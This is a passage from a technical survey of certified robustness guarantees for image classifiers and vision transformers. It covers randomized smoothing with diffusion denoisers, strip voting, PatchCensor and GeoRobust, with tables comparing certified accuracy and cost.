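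A perfectly accurate and certifiable classifier exists whenever images of different classes are far enough apart. It can score each class as minus the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class. Moving the input changes each score by at most the distance moved, so the margin between two classes shrinks by at most twice that distance. If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, every image has a margin of at least $2r$, and its predicted class stays the same for any change shorter than $r$.

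This condition is easy to meet at the radii in use. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 10 grey levels in every pixel value are about 2.17 apart, which allows a radius of 1.09, nearly eight times 36/255. At much larger radii, the conflict becomes unavoidable because the regions around images of different classes start to overlap.

Building this classifier requires having every image of every class in advance, but a real network must learn from a limited sample. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant, but they say the question is still open for functions with several outputs, such as a list of class scores. They also cite an estimate that doubling the training data for CIFAR-10 adds about 5% to certified accuracy, which suggests that a lack of data is part of what limits it.

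The results for LipNeXt also show that accuracy and certified accuracy are not strictly opposed at a radius of 36/255. With generated images and twice as many parameters, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.0% to 92.7% and its certified accuracy at that radius rose from 73.2% to 81.7%. Training for a larger radius still lowered accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter model has 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet when trained for a radius of 36/255, but only 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1, where its certified accuracy is 22.4%.

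Nobody has shown comparable progress for attention. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds its layers from steps down a convex function, and it cites another 2026 paper that uses the same idea to construct an attention layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1. This works because a short enough step down a smooth, bowl-shaped surface never moves two points further apart. Such a layer would remove the theoretical obstacle that Kim and colleagues identified, but a model using it would still have to classify images well. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

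## What can be guaranteed for full-size vision transformers?

Methods that treat the network as a black box can give guarantees for ViT-B/16 and larger models. They run the model many times on altered copies of an image and use only its outputs, so they need no bounds on attention or any other layer. However, the guarantees are narrower or weaker. They may cover only one kind of change, hold only with a stated confidence, or apply to a vote over many runs instead of to the network itself.

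### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Shao and colleagues used to compare transformers with convolutional networks, turns an existing classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and answers with the class that the network chooses most often. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that this answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

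$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ is a lower bound on the top class's share of the votes. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With σ = 0.5 and a share of 0.99, it is 2.33, and the radius is 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case, a network whose top class loses the most votes when the image moves. At the original image, 99% of the noisy copies vote for the top class. Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so some copies become more likely. In the worst case, the 1% that vote differently are the copies whose likelihood rises fastest, those farthest out in the direction of the move. The boundary between the classes is then flat and lies 1.16 from the original image. For this network, the top class's share falls to 91% after a move of 0.5, 63% after 1.0 and 50%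 after 1.16. Every other network with the same starting share keeps at least as many votes for the top class.

The vote share alone can't justify a larger radius, because the network could have a flat boundary. This argument holds whatever the network computes, so it applies equally to convolutional networks and transformers.

Nobody can calculate a neural network's exact vote share, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on that class's share with 99.9% confidence. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies vote for one class, the lower bound is about 0.9865, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.11 instead of the 1.16 that a share of 0.99 would give. The program abstains if the bound is one half or less.

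Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues, who developed the LipNeXt model, consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses. They also argue that a lower failure rate would require far more noisy copies, but this seems overstated. In the example above, reducing the failure rate to one in a million with the same 10,000 copies lowers the radius only from 1.11 to 1.08. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the confidence level.

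Computing time is a more serious objection. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds with a ResNet-50. Classifying a photograph without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. No perturbation within the certified radius can change the true majority, but an attacker may be able to bring it so close to half that a small sample can't settle the vote.

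The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 10,000 votes agree, the lower bound on the share is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. Ten times as many votes raise the limit only to 3.8σ. A much larger radius requires more noise, which makes the image harder to recognize.

### Removing the noise first

Noise with σ = 0.5 typically changes each pixel value by more than 100 grey levels, and an ordinary pretrained classifier can't classify such noisy images reliably. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images and reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a trained denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier and reached 33%. The theorem still applies when the denoiser and classifier are treated as one network.

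In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) obtained much better results using models that others had already trained. Their denoiser was a diffusion model with 552 million parameters, a network trained to remove noise from images and normally used to generate pictures from pure noise. The classifier was BEiT-Large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. They tested 1,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy by Euclidean radius.

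| Noise σ | No perturbation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros are at radii above the limit of 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for the first row and 1.6 for the second. Each row is a different smoothed classifier, so no single classifier in the table achieves both the 71.1% at radius 0.5 and the 29.5% at radius 2.0.

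At the time, 71.1% was 14 points above the best earlier result at that radius. At radius 1.0, the 54.3% is still far above the 22.4% of the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt, although LipNeXt's certificate is deterministic and needs only one pass. Carlini and colleagues report that their combined model takes 1.5 seconds per image. If that is the time for one noisy copy, 10,000 copies take about four hours.

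On CIFAR-10, the pretrained ViT-B/16 reached 63.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 55.7% for a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network. The transformer was less affected by the slightly unnatural images that the denoiser produces. Fine-tuning both models on such images removed much of this advantage. The transformer then reached 65.5% at radius 0.5 and the Wide-ResNet 63.8%, and the Wide-ResNet did slightly better at radii of 0.75 and 1.0.

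A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues used a single step. The resulting image is blurry but mostly faithful to the original. The usual many-step process adds fresh noise along the way and tends to invent details that can change the image's class. A many-step method without fresh noise raised the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 transformer at σ = 1.0 from 50.8% with the single step to 54.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy.

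Three papers from 2025 improve different parts of this procedure. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) certifies a many-step denoiser that adapts to the image. It treats each step as a noisy release of information about the image and bounds the combined effect of all the steps using differential privacy, a theory that limits how much such releases can reveal. The paper reports higher certified and standard accuracy on ImageNet under one strategy for guiding the denoiser.

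Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, work on the classifier. When a single-step denoiser misjudges the noise, the image it returns is

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(\text{true noise} - \text{estimated noise}),$$

so the same misjudgement does more damage at higher noise levels. They search for noise patterns that lead to the worst classification errors after denoising, much as PGD searches for perturbations, and train the classifier on the results. They report the best certified accuracy to date on ImageNet for Euclidean perturbations.

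Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each image instead of using one row of the table for all of them. An attacker could alter the image so that the program picks a different noise level, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose the level and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, they report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier work at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

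### What a Euclidean radius means for ℓ∞ attacks

Like the Lipschitz certificates, smoothing gives Euclidean radii, which can't be compared directly with ℓ∞ radii. Cohen and colleagues point out that on ImageNet, a Euclidean radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel, 25 in each of 100 pixels or 8 in each of 1,000. All of these changes fall outside an ℓ∞ radius of one grey level.

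A Euclidean guarantee can be converted into an ℓ∞ guarantee, though some of the guarantee is lost. If each of $n$ values moves by ε, the perturbation's Euclidean length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, so a Euclidean certificate with at least that radius covers the whole ℓ∞ range. The table applies this rule to the results of Carlini and colleagues, using the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for CIFAR-10 and BEiT-Large with σ = 1.0 for ImageNet.

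| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Euclidean radius needed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.22 | at least 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.43 | at least 65.5% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 1.52 | at least 29.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 | 0% (limit is 3.2) |

The first row is well above the roughly 60% accuracy of the two small benchmark transformers on unperturbed images. The second is close to the 66.0% that α,β-CROWN proved for a convolutional network trained for certification. However, these figures apply to a vote over 100,000 noisy copies of each image, they carry a small chance of error for each image, and ViT-B/16 was pre-trained on a much larger collection of photographs.

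The method works less well for large photographs because the required radius grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. The conversion certifies nothing at these noise levels for a radius of 4/255, the usual choice for adversarial training on ImageNet.

### Votes over strips of the image

An adversarial patch can change its pixels by any amount, so a limit on the perturbation's length is of little use. The defence can instead rely on the patch's small area. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) classify many narrow strips of the image separately and count the votes.

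Each strip, or column ablation, shows the classifier a vertical band 19 pixels wide and masks everything else. A photograph 224 pixels wide has 224 such strips, one for each starting position, with strips at the right edge continuing on the left. A patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of the photograph, can overlap at most

$$32 + 19 - 1 = 50$$

of them. In the worst case, the attacker turns 50 votes for the leading class into votes for the runner-up. The leader loses 50 and the runner-up gains 50, so any lead above 100 is safe.

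For example, if an attacker controls 50 votes, a class that leads by 116, with 170 votes to 54, still wins by 120 to 104 after the worst attack. A class that leads by only 96, with 160 votes to 64, could lose by 110 to 114. The guarantee is certain because the method uses no random noise. The guarantee covers a patch with any contents, in any position, provided the patch is no larger than assumed.

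Vision transformers suit this defence in two ways. Attention can connect all the visible parts of the strip in the first block, while a convolutional network has to pass information through masked areas. A transformer can also skip the masked areas. Salman and colleagues first add the position vectors, so that each token keeps information about its location, and then drop every token whose patch is fully masked. With 16-pixel patches, a 19-pixel strip usually touches two columns of the grid, which leaves 28 of the 196 patch tokens and reduces the number of attention scores by a factor of about 46.

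The table gives results on ImageNet. The times are for classifying 1,024 images.

| Smoothed model | Accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 s |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 694.5 s |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 s |
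| ViT-B, 37-pixel strips | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 s |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 s |

Each transformer is more accurate than the convolutional network of similar size, can be certified on at least 10 percentage points more images, and runs 11 to 22 times as fast. This reverses the attack results, in which a single optimized patch fooled DeiT-small about twice as often as ResNet-50. The smoothed transformer is safer because most strips don't contain the patch, so the patch's tokens can't attract attention from the rest of the image.

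Wider strips show more of the object but are also more likely to overlap the patch. With 37-pixel strips, a 32-pixel patch can affect 68 votes, so the winning class must lead by more than 136 votes. On ImageNet, the wider strips still raise accuracy by about 4 points with almost no loss of certified accuracy. Using only every tenth strip makes the defence nearly ten times faster, though it still takes about five times as long as one ordinary pass through a ResNet-50.

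The smoothed ViT-B is still less accurate than the ordinary one, which classifies 81.8% of images correctly. Salman and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall if the evidence for the class lies in a small part of the image, because many strips will miss it.

### Hiding one region at a time

PatchCensor instead shows the transformer nearly the whole image, hiding one small region at a time. *Patch Robustness Certification for Transformer via Black-box Testing Approach* (Huang, 2023) describes it as a warning system that detects possible attacks but doesn't try to recover the right answer.

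A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most three columns and three rows of the transformer's 16-pixel grid. PatchCensor therefore hides a square of three by three tokens by preventing all other tokens from attending to it. The square has 12 possible positions in each direction, or 144 in all. PatchCensor runs the transformer once normally and once for each position, and accepts the answer only if all 145 runs produce it.

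Suppose all the runs classify the original photograph as "dog", and an attacker then adds a patch. At least one of the 144 masks hides the patch completely. In that run, the transformer receives the same input as before, so it still outputs "dog". The attacker can make other runs disagree, which triggers a warning, but can't make all of them agree on another class.

The answer comes from the unmasked run, so accuracy on ImageNet is 81.8%, the same as for the ordinary transformer. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as the patch grows. An image counts as certified if the answer is correct and all runs agree. The last column gives the share of unaltered images on which the runs disagree when the model has not been fine-tuned.

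| Patch width | Share of image | Masked runs | Certified accuracy | After fine-tuning | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 169 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 19.7% |
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 144 | 67.2% | 69.4% | 26.5% |
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 121 | 61.9% | 65.0% | 33.0% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 100 | 56.4% | 60.5% | 39.6% |
| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 81 | 50.5% | 55.4% | 46.3% |
| 96 pixels | 18.4% | 64 | 44.1% | 50.7% | 53.3% |
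| 112 pixels | 25.0% | 49 | 37.1% | 45.6% | 60.9% |

The 81.8% figure does not count these warnings as errors. When protecting against a 32-pixel patch, the system would raise a false alarm on more than a quarter of ordinary photographs. That may be tolerable if a person can check the flagged images, but not if the system has to act on every one.

The transformer architecture also helps. When Huang applied the same masking scheme to a ResNet-50 with 80.6% accuracy, certified accuracy for a 32-pixel patch was 56.0%, compared with 67.2% for the transformer. This fits the earlier finding that transformers lose little accuracy when patches are missing. Fine-tuning on images with hidden regions helps the transformer most when the hidden region is large.

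PatchCensor's guarantee applies only if all the runs agreed on the original photograph, which the user of an attacked system never sees. In one of Huang's examples, 69 runs on an unaltered picture gave the correct class, "mud turtle", and 53 gave "terrapin". After an attack, all 122 runs gave "terrapin", and the system accepted the wrong answer. Strip voting doesn't have this weakness, because a lead of more than 100 votes on the image received shows that the answer would have been the same without the patch.

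Huang therefore describes the guarantee as statistical. Certified accuracy on test images estimates how often the system will be correct and safe on similar images, but agreement between the runs doesn't prove that a particular image is unaltered.

### Rotation, shift and scaling

Wang and colleagues use their tool GeoRobust to search for the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling, which are changes that a small ℓ∞ or Euclidean radius doesn't cover. Their tests on ImageNet allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling by up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels.

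The tool cuts the range of possibilities into boxes, then keeps cutting those that might contain a lower margin than any found so far. A small box qualifies if the margin at its centre is low, and a large one may qualify because most of it is unexplored.

This strategy comes from DIRECT, an optimization method from 1993. If the margin can't change faster than some rate $K$, a box of size $s$ can't contain a margin lower than the one at its centre minus $Ks$. DIRECT doesn't require a value for $K$, because it picks boxes that would be most promising for some value of $K$. GeoRobust picks more boxes per round than DIRECT, since a graphics card can test many images at once. Analysing all four dimensions took 4.5 seconds per image on average for a ResNet-50.

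The number of rounds needed to get close to the true worst case grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the error can take 16 times as many rounds. A user who doesn't know $K$ also can't tell how close the search has come.

The unproven lower bound that GeoRobust gives when it stops early can therefore be too high. Suppose the lowest margin found is 0.5, the steepest observed rate is 20, and the edge of the surrounding box is 0.01 away. The estimated lower bound is $0.5 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.3$, so GeoRobust reports the image as verified. But if the true rate is 60 somewhere in the box, the margin could fall to −0.1. The estimate also assumes that the worst combination lies in the box with the lowest margin found so far, but it could lie in another box.

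The table gives results for five of the 18 ImageNet classifiers tested. The "verified" column is based on these estimates, so its figures are not certified accuracies.

| Model | Unaltered images | Withstood the search | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| ViT, 86 million parameters | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| ViT, 300 million parameters | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
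| BEiT, large version | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

The middle column is more reliable because every failure comes with a counterexample. It shows that the 86-million-parameter ViT loses about half its accuracy under combinations of these everyday changes.

Some evidence suggests that the estimates are reasonable in simple cases. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, GeoRobust verified 74.8% of images, and a fine grid search also found no failure on 74.8%. However, that test varied only one number, the rotation angle, and a grid search can miss a failure between two grid points.

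### The guarantees side by side

| Method | What it establishes | Changes covered | Largest transformer in the main tests | Cost per image | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | The majority class stays the same, with stated confidence | Any change up to a Euclidean length | 305 million parameters, plus a denoiser with 552 million | 10,000 runs on ImageNet | The noise is random and Gaussian |
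| Strip voting | The class with the most votes stays the same | One patch with any contents | ViT-B, 86 million | 224 runs on a few tokens each | The patch is no larger than the stated size |
| PatchCensor | An attack can't make all runs agree on a different class | One patch with any contents | ViT-B/16, 86 million | 145 runs for a 32-pixel patch | All runs agreed on the original image, and the patch is no larger than the stated size |
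| GeoRobust | An estimated lower bound on the margin | Rotation, shift and scaling combined | ViT-L/16, about 300 million | A few seconds for a ResNet-50 | The search has found the right box and a high enough rate of change |
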